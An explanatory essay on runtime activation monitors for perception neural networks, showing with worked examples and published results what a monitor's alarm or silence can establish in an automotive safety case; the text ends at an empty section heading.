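# What an alarm or a silence from a neural-network activation monitor can support in a safety case

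## What does an activation monitor check, and what does a safety case need from it?

An activation monitor is a program that runs alongside a trained neural network and compares the network's internal values on each new input with those produced by the training data. Engineers use the training data to define a set of values called the familiar region. The monitor raises an alarm if the new values fall outside this region and stays silent otherwise. Most of the research concerns perception, where a network uses camera images or lidar scans to estimate things about the surroundings, such as the position of the car ahead, and a road vehicle, aircraft or robot acts on those estimates.

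Perception needs an indirect check of this kind because the right answer isn't available during operation. In other software, a runtime check can often read the true state of the system and compare it with a specification. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that for a perception network, no on-board component can determine whether there really is a pedestrian in the picture. (A DNN is a deep neural network, one with many layers.) A monitor can therefore detect errors only by comparison with another sensor, physical laws, the preceding frames, or the way the network normally arrives at its output. Activation monitors use the last of these.

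The network's own confidence score is a poor substitute for an activation monitor. For their tutorial, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan trained digit classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, then tested them on 10,000 pictures of clothing. The classifiers labelled around 4,000 of the pictures as digits, with stated probabilities between 0.95 and 1.

### Layers and activations

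A neural network computes in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight set during training, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the neuron's activation. A very common function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, if a ReLU neuron with the weights 2 and −1 receives 0.5 and 0.3, the sum is 0.7 and the neuron outputs 0.7. If it receives 0.1 and 0.6, the sum is −0.4 and it outputs 0. The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest number.

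Monitors usually check a layer close to the output. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) justifies this choice by explicitly assuming that activations in those layers are similar for inputs of the same class and different for inputs of different classes. Other researchers' work supports this assumption about trained networks, but it is not a theorem, and much of what we can conclude from a monitor depends on how well it holds.

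### Building the on-off pattern monitor

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded only whether each neuron is on or off. After training, the engineers run the whole training set through the network again and look at one chosen ReLU layer. They write 1 for every neuron with an activation above zero and 0 for every other neuron, so a layer of three neurons with activations 0, 0 and 1.7 gives the pattern 001. They keep the pattern only if the network classified the image correctly, and they store a separate set of patterns for each class, such as stop sign or speed limit.

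This raw set is too small to be useful. The layer that Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka monitored in their digit classifier has 40 neurons, which allows about 1.1 trillion patterns, but MNIST has only 60,000 training images. An ordinary new image can easily flip one neuron and produce a pattern that no training image produced. They therefore enlarged each set using Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two patterns differ. An engineer chooses a whole number γ (gamma), and the familiar region for a class, which they call the "γ-comfort zone", then contains every pattern within γ flipped bits of a recorded one.

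Suppose that the training images of some class produced the single pattern 001. To enlarge the set by one bit, let each position in turn take either value:

- With the first bit free, the patterns are 001 and 101.
- With the second bit free, they are 001 and 011.
- With the third bit free, they are 000 and 001.

Together these make {000, 001, 011, 101}, half of the eight possible patterns. Repeating the step on the enlarged set gives γ = 2 and adds 010, 100 and 111, so only 110 would still trigger an alarm. At γ = 3 the set contains all eight patterns and the monitor can never raise an alarm. In real layers the set covers a much smaller share of the possible patterns. With 40 neurons, for example, a single recorded pattern grows to just 821 patterns at γ = 2. But every increase in γ still reduces alarms by loosening the meaning of "familiar".

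They stored the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one bit at each level and merges branches that continue identically. Letting one bit take either value is a standard operation on such diagrams, so enlarging the set takes little computation. Looking up a pattern means following one path through the graph, with at most one step per monitored neuron, however many patterns the set holds. The graph can grow large, though, and the practical limit is around 200 neurons. In a wider layer, the engineers monitor only the neurons that most influence the class in question and let the others take any value. They measure influence by the derivative of the class's output with respect to each neuron. For a classifier of German traffic signs, Cheng and colleagues built a monitor for the stop sign alone and watched a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons.

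In operation, the network first predicts a class for the new image. The monitor then checks whether the watched layer's on-off pattern is in the set for that class. It raises an alarm if the pattern is missing and stays silent otherwise.

In the 2018 paper, engineers choose γ using a validation set of labelled images that were not used in training and should follow the same distribution as the images in operation. They raise γ step by step and measure how often the monitor raises an alarm and how many of the alarms fall on misclassified images. With γ = 0, the traffic-sign monitor raised an alarm on 32.92% of the validation images, although the network misclassified only about 3% of them. With γ = 3, alarms fell to 4.58% of the images. The engineers thus use the correctness of the network's classifications twice, when they discard the patterns of misclassified training images and when they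 tune γ. The lookup does not use it, because it only compares one string of bits with a stored set. The tuning criterion also considers only alarms, so it leaves open how many misclassified images raise none.

### Boxes and Gaussian intervals

On-off patterns discard the size of an activation, so 0.01 and 100 count the same. The box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues keeps the sizes. For each class, the engineers again collect the activations of the correctly classified training images, but as lists of numbers. They sort these lists into clusters, because the activations of one class often form several separate groups, and a single box around all of them would include the empty space between. The smallest and largest values of each neuron in a cluster define its box, and the familiar region of a class is the union of its boxes.

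In a two-neuron example from the paper, the training inputs of one class have first activations between 0 and 0.04 and second activations between 0.27 and 0.39. A new input with the same predicted class and activations (0.02, 0.35) raises no alarm, while (0.10, 0.35) does, because its first activation is above 0.04. Each box takes two stored numbers per neuron, regardless of the amount of training data, and in the paper's experiments the check took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop. If the monitor covers several layers, it stays silent only when the activations lie inside a box at every layer. The engineers can widen the boxes, much as they would raise γ. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling widened them by 10% for the traffic signs, because there were fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few to show the full range of activations.

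Box and pattern monitors are built so that every training input used to define the familiar region lies inside it, but Gaussian monitors don't guarantee this. In *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues compute the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's activation for each class, and treat values within about two standard deviations of the mean as normal. If the activations follow a bell curve, this interval holds 95% of them. A layer of 40 neurons will therefore have two out of range on average, even on a routine image, so an alarm at the first violation would be useless. The monitor instead counts the neurons within range and raises an alarm when the count falls below a threshold.

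The bell curve is an assumption, and the paper's histograms show that it fits some neurons well and others only roughly. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues recommend Chebyshev's inequality as a more cautious basis, since it holds for any distribution with a finite variance. But it guarantees much less: at least 8 in 9 values lie within three standard deviations of the mean, compared with 99.7% under the bell curve.

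Later work has mixed and extended these designs. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) combines Gaussian intervals with the clustering of the box monitor. *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues) extends a classifier monitor to networks that locate objects in an image. All of these monitors still compare activations with stored activations.

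### Safety cases and contracts

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It starts from a claim, for example that a car on a motorway in daylight keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones about perception, planning and brakes, and gives reasons why these are together enough to establish it. Evidence such as test reports, mathematical proofs and field records supports the smallest claims.

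For road vehicles, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, sets the goal that no unreasonable risk should remain from hazards caused by insufficiencies in a function's specification or performance. ISO 26262, a separate series of standards, covers faults such as hardware failures, so a network that runs as built but fails to detect a car is a SOTIF problem.

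Safety engineers often write the smaller claims as assume-guarantee contracts. Such a contract states that a component delivers a guarantee whenever an assumption about its inputs holds. The case study that Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka chose for their pattern monitor, a network that picks out the front car for a highway pilot, shows where contracts would go. With invented numbers, a chain might look like this:

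- Perception assumes that the camera image comes from the conditions for which the engineers designed the network. It guarantees that the reported gap to the front car is within two metres of the true gap.
- Planning assumes that the reported gap is within two metres of the true one. It guarantees a speed that leaves room to stop, and it never demands harder braking than the car can deliver.
- Control assumes that the demanded braking is within the car's ability. It guarantees that the car follows the planned speed to within a set tolerance.

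The guarantee of perception satisfies the assumption of planning, and the guarantee of planning satisfies the assumption of control. Different teams can check the contracts separately. But no component guarantees the images that perception receives. If the camera delivers an image the network wasn't designed for, the perception contract gives no guarantee, and the assumptions of the later contracts lose their support. A monitor seems like the natural way to fill this gap. The engineers make the first assumption monitor-backed, meaning that a monitor is meant to establish during operation whether it holds, and they add a fallback for alarms, such as braking, handing over to the driver or relying on the radar.

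Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, already uses a monitor in this role. The procedure that Cheng and colleagues describe in the tutorial starts with a single box at some layer *l*, which gives each neuron *i* an interval [mᵢ, Mᵢ] covering all its values on the data set plus a small buffer. A verification tool then searches for any list of activations *v*, with every vᵢ inside its interval, from which the remaining layers would compute an output that the engineers have declared unsafe. If the tool proves that no such list exists, then no input whose activations stay within the box can lead to an unsafe output. The proof doesn't need to cover millions of possible pixel values or the layers before *l*. It does depend on the assumption that the activations at layer *l* lie in the box. Because this assumption is about activations, the monitor checks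 exactly that on every input. The perception contract in the motorway example, however, assumes something about the outside world and guarantees something about a true distance, and neither is a statement about activations.

An alarm must also come early enough for the fallback to work. A camera that delivers ten images a second lets the monitor raise an alarm every tenth of a second, and a car at 30 metres per second travels three metres in that time. If the monitor misses the error in several frames before raising an alarm, there may be too little road left for the fallback. The tutorial illustrates this with a car that brakes fully only once the monitor has detected the error.

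### Four rates

To use a monitor as evidence, a safety case needs numbers. Suppose that engineers test a network and its monitor on 1,000 labelled images and obtain these (invented) counts:

| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction wrong | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Prediction correct | 30 | 930 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of wrong predictions on which the monitor raises an alarm, here 20 of 40, or 50%. The *miss rate* is the probability of silence given a wrong prediction, here also 50%. The *silent error rate* is the probability that the prediction is wrong given silence, here 20 of 950, or about 2.1%. *Alarm precision* is the probability that the prediction is wrong given an alarm, here 20 of 50, or 40%.

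The miss rate and the silent error rate both count the same 20 images but divide them by different totals, so the miss rate is 50% and the silent error rate is about 2%. The silent error rate can be low simply because the network is accurate. If the monitor in this example were always silent, the silent error rate would still be only 4%, but recall would be zero. A safety case needs the silent error rate if it relies on the network's output when the monitor is silent, and it also needs the recall if it counts the monitor as a barrier against the network's errors.

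Published figures need careful reading because researchers often count something other than wrong predictions. Hashemi and colleagues define their Gaussian monitor's detection rate as the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that it flags, meaning inputs that don't come from the distribution of the training data. Their "false alarm rate" is the share of flagged inputs that are not OOD, whereas many other authors use the term for the share of inputs deserving no alarm that are flagged. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling tested the box monitor on networks trained on only some of the classes in a data set. These networks are certain to misclassify an image from a left-out class because they have no correct label for it, so detecting novelty in such a test is largely the same as detecting errors.

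Hashemi and colleagues (2024) call an input out-of-model-scope (OMS) if the particular network gives a wrong answer on it, whether or not the input is out-of-distribution (OOD). A stop sign half covered in snow may be OOD for a network trained on summer pictures, but it is not OMS if the network still classifies it correctly. The same network may classify a clear summer photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit sign, even though the training set contains thousands of similar photographs. That photograph is OMS but not OOD, and a monitor that works as intended may well stay silent on it.

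A safety case might offer a monitor's silence as evidence for either of two claims. The first is that the input resembles the training data. The second, which is much stronger, is that the prediction is correct. The planner in the motorway example needs the second claim, because its own guarantee depends on the true gap to the car ahead. The monitor's silence shows only that certain activations lie in a region built from earlier activations. Either claim therefore needs further argument, and the strength of that argument depends on the available proofs and measurements.

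## What follows with certainty from each verdict?

A monitor reaches its verdict by looking up activations in a stored set, so each verdict supports a few statements that are true on every input, regardless of the monitor's error rates. These statements are weaker than "unfamiliar" and "familiar" in their everyday sense, and for the monitors described so far, none of them is about whether the prediction is correct.

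### What an alarm entails

If the network predicts "stop sign" and a pattern monitor with threshold γ raises an alarm, no recorded stop-sign pattern is within γ flipped bits of the new one, because the stored set contains every pattern within γ flipped bits of a recorded one. An alarm from a box monitor means that the new activations lie outside every box for the predicted class. If the engineers widened the boxes by a margin δ on each side, every list of activations recorded for that class differs from the new one by more than δ in at least one neuron.

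The monitor records patterns only from training images that the network classified correctly. The 2018 digit classifier of Cheng and colleagues had a training accuracy of 99.34%, so about 400 training images contributed no pattern. If one of them turned up again in operation, the monitor could raise an alarm even though the image was in the training set. The monitor also keeps a separate set of patterns for each class, so a pattern common among speed limit signs may still cause an alarm when the network predicts a stop sign.

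An alarm doesn't necessarily mean that the input is far from the training data. If a neuron's largest recorded value is 1 and the box has no margin, a value of 1.01 triggers an alarm even when every other neuron matches a training example exactly.

### What silence entails

If the monitor is silent, the activations must lie in the familiar region, but how informative that is depends on the region's shape. With a pattern monitor, silence means that at least one correctly classified training image of the predicted class has a pattern within γ bits of the input's. The pattern records only whether each watched neuron is on or off. For the stop-sign monitor at γ = 3, up to three of the 21 watched neurons can differ from the nearest recorded pattern, and the other 63 neurons in the layer can take any values.

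A box monitor can stay silent on an input whose activations are far from those of every training example. If two training examples have the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the smallest box around them is the unit square, which also contains (0, 1), a full unit away from both. The possible distance grows with the number of neurons. Suppose a layer has 40 neurons, and one training example has the value 0 in all of them and the other has the value 1. The monitor stays silent on a new input with twenty zeros and twenty ones, which is about 4.5 units from both examples. It raises an alarm on an input with 1.01 in one neuron and 1 in all the others, although that input is only 0.01 units from a training example.

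An over-approximation is a set that contains everything it should, and possibly more. Formal verification normally over-approximates the states a program can reach, so the extra states may cause false alarms but can't cause it to miss a fault. A monitor over-approximates the activations it accepts, so the extra activations cause silence on unfamiliar inputs rather than false alarms.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, studied this surplus in box monitors. They define a corner of a box as a small region in which every neuron is close to either its lowest or its highest accepted value. A corner is unsupported if no training input falls in it. A box over *d* neurons has 2^*d* corners, so a box over the 40 monitored neurons of a digit classifier has about 1.1 trillion. If the corners don't overlap, each of the 60,000 training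 images can occupy at most one, so at most one corner in 18 million is supported.

They then took 1,000 unsupported corners, drew ten lists of activations from each and passed them through the remaining layers. Many of these made the network assign a high probability to one class, although no training data lay nearby. To fix this, they retrained only the layers after the monitored one, so that activations from these corners would give each of the ten digits a probability of about 0.1. The earlier layers hadn't changed, so the monitor remained valid. Test accuracy went from 98.8% to 98.84%. This is a sensible patch, since low confidence can then serve as a warning where the box monitor gives none. But 1,000 corners are a tiny fraction of a trillion, and the experiment doesn't prove that the network now gives low confidence in the rest.

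Clustering removes some of the surplus by replacing one large box with several small ones. In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) measure this reduction by dividing the large box into a grid of equal cells and counting the cells that the small boxes touch. In one example, five points in two dimensions give a grid of 25 cells. Sorting the points into two clusters produces boxes that touch only seven cells, or 28%. If clustering continued until every training example had its own box, the monitor would raise an alarm on practically every new input.

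### Neither verdict settles correctness

An alarm can accompany a correct prediction. At γ = 0, the traffic-sign monitor raised an alarm on about ten times as many validation images as the network misclassified, so most of those alarms must have accompanied correct predictions.

In their study of corners, Cheng and colleagues constructed an example in which the monitor stays silent although the prediction is wrong. They started with a picture of a 1 that the digit classifier recognised and altered its pixels step by step until the activations fell into a chosen unsupported corner. The box monitor accepts this corner, but the network classified the altered picture as a 4. Such pictures were hard to find when the corners were very small, but they note that only formal verification could show that none exists.

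Tighter boxes would exclude that picture, but no tightening can remove a more general counterexample. Suppose two images of different classes produce identical activations at the monitored layer. The remaining layers compute the output from these activations alone, so the network predicts the same class for both and must be wrong about at least one. The monitor also gives both the same verdict, because it uses only the activations and the predicted class. If one is a correctly classified training image, the monitor is silent on both, including the one the network misclassifies. This is true of any region that contains the training activations, whether it consists of patterns, boxes or something more elaborate.

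This case is plausible because networks routinely discard information. The ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 from the previous section outputs 0.7 for the inputs 0.5 and 0.3, and also for 0.6 and 0.5. It outputs 0 for every pair with a negative weighted sum. A full layer has many neurons and keeps more information, but training only favors keeping what separates the training classes. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) presents images with visibly different content for which a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, gave exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes. The researchers constructed these images deliberately, so the result proves that such collisions exist but doesn't indicate how often a camera would record one.

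A new kind of object can cause much the same problem without anyone's intent. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to classify pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, which it necessarily misclassifies because it has no class for them. Training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the activations for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats. The researchers scored each picture by the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far its activations lie from the nearest class centre, relative to the spread of the training activations. The score ranked a random dog as more unusual than a random picture from the training classes with a probability of only 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5.

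Li and colleagues also tested how much of this failure a better detector could fix. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of both familiar and novel images, an advantage no real monitor has, and treated its remaining error as irreducible. Even for the largest network they tested, which was trained on images from across the internet, this error was above 5% on a difficult set of novel classes. They conclude that no method based on these activations could do better. That is slightly too strong, since a non-linear detector might separate some images that a linear one can't. But the conclusion is certain for familiar and novel images that produce identical activations. A monitor on an earlier layer could still separate such images if their activations differ there, but no monitor can separate them at the layer where their activations become identical or at any later layer.

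Researchers call this overlap feature collapse. The usual remedy, which *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) adopts, is to restrict the network during training so that distances between activations roughly follow distances between inputs. For any two inputs *x* and *x′* with activations *f(x)* and *f(x′)*, the restriction is

K₁ · distance(*x*, *x′*) ≤ distance(*f(x)*, *f(x′)*) ≤ K₂ · distance(*x*, *x′*)

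with positive constants K₁ and K₂. The left-hand inequality prevents collapse. If the new activations lie within *r* of those of a training image, the new image itself must lie within *r*/K₁ of that image. Silence could then support a claim about inputs, provided that the familiar region contains only points near training activations, which an ordinary box doesn't ensure.

The distance is hard to choose. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) requires that inputs with different meanings never share a representation, but nobody has a formula for distance in meaning. Distance in pixels is easy to compute but often misleading, because a change of lighting alters every pixel of a stop sign without changing its meaning, while a small sticker that does change its meaning alters few. Even a perfect distance would establish only that the input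 resembles a training image, and the network may still get that input wrong.

### The "sure guarantee" argument

Cheng and colleagues nevertheless argue that certainty gives pattern monitors an advantage in certification. They compare them with detectors that are themselves trained, such as a second network that tries to recognise manipulated images. Their argument runs as follows:

- The stored set is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it contains every recorded pattern without exception. If the monitor reports an unseen pattern, the report is therefore "always genuine".
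- A trained detector can offer only a statistical claim, for example that its reports are right with a certain probability.
- Engineers estimate such a probability on a test set. In autonomous driving, the test set will very likely differ from what the vehicle meets on the road, where rare and unforeseen events occur, so the estimate is hard to certify.
- The monitor's "sure guarantee" doesn't depend on the test set, which makes the monitor relatively easier to certify.

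In his later work, Cheng also presents this soundness as an aid to homologation, the official approval of a vehicle type.

The statement about the alarm holds in fog, in a foreign city and under deliberate attack, because it makes no assumption about where inputs come from. An assessor can check it by inspecting a short program and running the recorded images through the monitor again, which should produce no alarms. However, the check depends on the implementation. Wu and colleagues list implementation errors among the threats to such monitors, because building and querying a box both require precise computation. If the vehicle's chip rounds numbers differently from the computer that built the boxes, an activation at the edge of a box could fall outside it.

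The argument is weak because the guarantee concerns novelty, while the hazard comes from error. A monitor that stores every training image pixel by pixel and raises an alarm on any other image gives only genuine alarms in the same sense, but it would be useless in a car because practically every camera image is new. A pattern monitor with a very large γ never raises an alarm, so the guarantee holds trivially. The guarantee therefore applies to these two monitors as much as to a useful one.

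A monitor is useful if its alarms tend to fall on errors and its silences on correct predictions. Engineers try to achieve this by choosing γ on a validation set, but that set, like a test set, can differ from what the car meets on the road. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they assume that the share of errors among alarms stays the same in operation. Their argument is therefore independent of test data only when it claims that a pattern is new. A safety case that also makes claims about wrong predictions still needs the statistics. The guarantee also covers only alarms, whereas undetected errors reach the planner while the monitor is silent.

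I'd put the remaining value of the argument this way:

 a safety case may state as plain fact that an alarm marks a pattern outside the stored set, and it must argue separately for any consequence of that fact.

### Provably robust monitors

An alarm can be a nuisance even when the activations really have left the familiar region. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) ran a monitor on a laboratory race track and found that slight changes in daylight could push activations out of the region although nothing unusual had happened. His remedy is to enlarge the region. For each training input, the engineers compute a lower and an upper bound on each monitored neuron over all versions of the input whose values differ from the original by at most Δ (delta), either in the pixels or at a chosen earlier layer. They then build the familiar region from these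 bounds instead of the single recorded values.

The earlier neuron has weights 2 and −1. If its inputs are 0.5 and 0.3 and each can vary by up to Δ = 0.1, the weighted sum ranges from 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 to 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. The neuron is on across this whole range, so the monitor stores a 1. For a training example with inputs 0.3 and 0.5, the sum ranges from −0.2 to 0.4. The neuron may be on or off, so the monitor accepts either bit.

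Cheng proves that if this monitor raises an alarm, every training input differs from the new one by more than Δ in at least one component at the chosen layer. If that layer is the image itself, the new image differs from every training image by more than Δ in at least one pixel value. With this refinement, an alarm based on activations deep in the network supports a claim about images, which an assessor can understand without knowing the network.

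The proof doesn't make silence stronger evidence, because the familiar region only grows and silence then rules out less than before. In some cases, the proof guarantees silence on an error. Cheng's construction uses one region for the whole training set, without discarding misclassified inputs or separating the classes, so the monitor must stay silent on every training input that the network gets wrong. It must also stay silent on an adversarial example, an image altered slightly to cause a misclassification, if the alteration to a training image stays within Δ. Separate regions for each class might catch some of these, but the guarantee of no alarm would then not hold when the alteration changed the predicted class.

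On the race track, where a network computed waypoints from camera images, the robust monitor reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images. At ten images a second, that is one false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16. Cheng reports that the detection rate for darkness, a construction site and ice on the track stayed "roughly the same", but he gives no figures and calls the evaluation preliminary. Some other monitors in the test had no false alarms but hardly raised any warnings.

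### Resolution boxes

For each class, Wu and colleagues build one set of boxes from the training inputs that the network correctly assigned to that class and another from the inputs it wrongly assigned to that class. Their monitor accepts an input if its activations lie only in a "correct" box, returns "uncertainty" if they lie in both kinds of box, and rejects everything else.

In the worked example, a small network assigns six training inputs to class 1, four of them correctly. A single box around the four correct inputs runs from 0.078 to 0.79 on the first neuron and from 0.062 to 0.71 on the second. The two misclassified inputs, at (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381), lie inside it. An ordinary box monitor would be silent on both, but a monitor that also has a box around the errors returns "uncertainty". If the engineers split the correct inputs into two clusters and draw a box around each,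 the errors fall between the boxes and the monitor rejects them.

This is the first design in which acceptance rules out any errors with certainty. The monitor never accepts a training input that the network misclassified, because every such input lies in an "incorrect" box for the predicted class. It also never accepts a new input with the same predicted class whose activations fall in that box. But the guarantee covers only the boxes built from recorded errors, and a well-trained network makes few errors in training. The digit classifier in the experiments had a training accuracy of 99.76%, which leaves about 144 errors among 60,000 images from which to build the "incorrect" boxes for all ten digits. A new kind of error can fall in a "correct" box and outside all the "incorrect" ones, and the monitor will accept it.

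The other two verdicts don't entail an error either. "Uncertainty" means that two boxes overlap at this point, and both may be mostly empty there. Wu and colleagues give two possible causes: the boxes are too coarse, or the network mixes the activations of right and wrong predictions. Smaller clusters can remove the overlap in the first case, but the researchers warn that they can also remove it artificially, by shrinking boxes until each holds a single training example. A rejection covers both activations that resemble known errors and activations that resemble none on record. The algorithm checks the two kinds of box separately before it combines the results, so engineers could report these cases as different verdicts with almost no extra work, and a fallback might reasonably treat them differently.

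## Is a familiar input likely to be classified correctly?

A prediction may be more likely to be correct when the monitor is silent, though silence doesn't prove that it is. Networks usually do well on data like their training data and worse on other data, so errors should be rarer among familiar inputs. Engineers can test this hypothesis on any labelled data set by checking whether wrong predictions coincide with alarms.

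Many published tests instead check whether the alarms occur on inputs from a different data set. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) examined how misleading these tests can be.

### Two definitions of an unsafe input

Let Ω(x) be the true answer for an input x, and f(x) the network's answer. The scope of the network is the set of inputs on which it is right:

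D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

In the out-of-model-scope (OMS) setting, the ideal monitor raises an alarm exactly when x lies outside D_f. The out-of-distribution (OOD) setting replaces D_f in this rule with D_ID, the set of inputs from the same distribution as the training data.

Only the first definition refers to the network f. If engineers retrain the network on the same data with different starting weights, its scope changes, and so does the right verdict on some inputs, but D_ID stays the same.

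The same monitor can be used in either setting. In both, researchers build monitors from the training data, often from the same activations, and they disagree only about which alarms to count as correct. The OOD setting is therefore a proxy for the OMS setting, and it works to the extent that D_ID and D_f coincide. The two stop signs described earlier show how they can differ. An ideal OOD monitor rejects the snow-covered sign because it is unfamiliar, even though the network classifies it correctly. Engineers call this a loss of availability. The monitor also accepts the clear summer sign, which is familiar but misclassified, and accepting that error is a loss of safety.

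Using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck, Guérin and colleagues found that a network can classify an unfamiliar input correctly and a familiar one incorrectly. When they brightened the photographs so much that the network misclassified most of them, it still recognised one cat. It also misclassified an unaltered frog from the standard test set.

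### Where does the familiar end?

The OOD setting needs a boundary around D_ID, and nobody knows where to draw it. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps and measured the network's accuracy at each step:

| Brightness factor | 1 (original) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.7% | 80.4% | 55.2% | 37.9% |

Accuracy falls at every step, but nothing in the series marks the point where the images stop being familiar. If a researcher calls everything from factor 2 upwards OOD, an ideal monitor rejects many images that the network classifies correctly. If the researcher starts at factor 4 instead, the monitor accepts the images at factor 3, and the network gets almost half of those wrong. The choice of boundary also affects a real monitor's test results. The OMS setting avoids the problem because it depends only on whether each of the network's answers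 was right.

Brightening is an example of covariate shift, a change in the inputs' appearance that leaves the correct label unchanged. Researchers disagree about whether to count such images as out-of-distribution (OOD). According to *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), studies of new-class detection count them all as in-distribution, while studies of failure detection count only the correctly classified ones as in-distribution. At least one earlier evaluation counted them all as OOD. An alarm on the same brightened image of a cat can therefore count as a false alarm in one paper and a correct detection in another.

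Guérin and colleagues consider two ways to decide which images are out-of-distribution (OOD). One research group had asked two people to label images as OOD and kept those on which both agreed, but an image that is hard for people isn't necessarily hard for a network. Alternatively, researchers could call a set of images OOD if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. This definition is clear once the threshold is chosen, but it applies to whole sets, so it can't determine whether a single image is OOD. It also depends on the network, which the definition was supposed to avoid.

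### What a perfect OOD detector misses

For their main experiment, Guérin and colleagues took three collections of images as familiar data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They paired each with nine OOD sets:

- Three sets contained only classes that the network didn't know.
- Three contained the familiar test images after a change in brightness, a blur or a coarsening of the pixels.
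- Three contained the familiar test images after an adversarial attack.

This gave 27 OOD data sets. With two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, there were 54 scenarios.

They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by raising an alarm on every image known to come from the OOD set and on no others. They then measured recall, the share of the network's wrong predictions that triggered an alarm. In the 18 scenarios with new classes, the median recall was below 0.93, so in at least half of them more than 7% of the errors went undetected. Recall was even lower for covariate shift and adversarial attacks.

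A little arithmetic explains these results. Let q be the share of OOD inputs in the test, s the network's error rate on them, and e its error rate on familiar inputs. A perfect OOD detector catches all the errors on OOD inputs and none of the others, so

recall = q·s / (q·s + (1 − q)·e)

For new classes, s is 1. If half of the inputs are OOD and the network errs on 7% of the familiar ones, recall is 0.5 / 0.535, or about 93%. For images at brightness factor 3, s is 0.448 and e is 0.063, so recall with the same mix is about 88%. More than half of the alarms would then be for inputs the network classified correctly.

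The formula also shows that recall depends strongly on the share of inputs that belong to new classes. If only one input in 100 belongs to a new class and the network still errs on 7% of the familiar ones, recall drops to about 13%, even with the same perfect detector. A car probably encounters mostly familiar things, so a benchmark with a large share of OOD images can make novelty detection look much better at catching errors than it would be on the road.

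Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors. Two use activations: the box monitor and the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre. The other four use the network's class scores. For each pair of monitors, the researchers tested statistically whether one was consistently better across the 54 scenarios, and the results depended on the setting. The box monitor clearly had the highest recall for wrong predictions, but not for OOD inputs. A team that chose its monitor by OOD results could therefore discard the one that catches the most errors.

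Five of the six monitors also needed a threshold. For each, the researchers used the threshold that gave the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and left open how engineers would find that threshold in practice.

In their last experiment, Guérin and colleagues tested whether to exclude misclassified training images when building the familiar region. One ResNet misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but such images tend to be outliers, and a single outlier can greatly enlarge a box. They built box monitors without clustering, once from all the training images and once from only the correctly classified ones. Leaving out the errors raised mean recall from 0.75 to 0.77, while mean precision stayed at 0.68. The gain is small, but it was consistent enough across the scenarios that chance is a very unlikely explanation (p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁹). This supports excluding misclassified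 images, as the designers of the pattern and box monitors had already done. For a safety case, it matters more that the improved monitor still missed almost a quarter of the errors on average.

### Does distance from the training data predict errors?

The perfect detector has only two outputs, so its results don't show whether *degrees* of familiarity are informative. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They also argue that researchers should score detectors on the classifier's failures. Their measure is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all possible thresholds. If a score carried no information about errors, this average would roughly equal the network's overall error rate.

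On ordinary CIFAR-100 test images, one of the networks tested had an error rate of about 8.4%. Ranking the images by the Mahalanobis distance of their activations brought the average error rate down to 2.1%. This supports the hypothesis, because among images from the familiar distribution, those with activations closer to the training data were much more likely to be classified correctly. But ranking by the network's own highest class probability brought the average lower, to 1.4%. The gap was wider when the test images showed unfamiliar subtypes of familiar classes, such as a breed of dog missing from the training set, with averages of 15.9% for the distance and 10.5% for the probability.

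Methods from OOD research were best only when the new classes had little in common with the training data. This is consistent with the results of Cheng and colleagues, whose digit classifiers were almost certain that thousands of pictures of clothing showed digits. Confidence is a poor guide to such inputs, but for smaller changes it seems to predict errors better than distance does. An engineer who wants to use a monitor's silence as evidence of correctness should therefore compare the monitor with confidence, a simple baseline, on the same errors. If confidence predicts them better, the monitor needs some other justification.

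### The case for novelty detection

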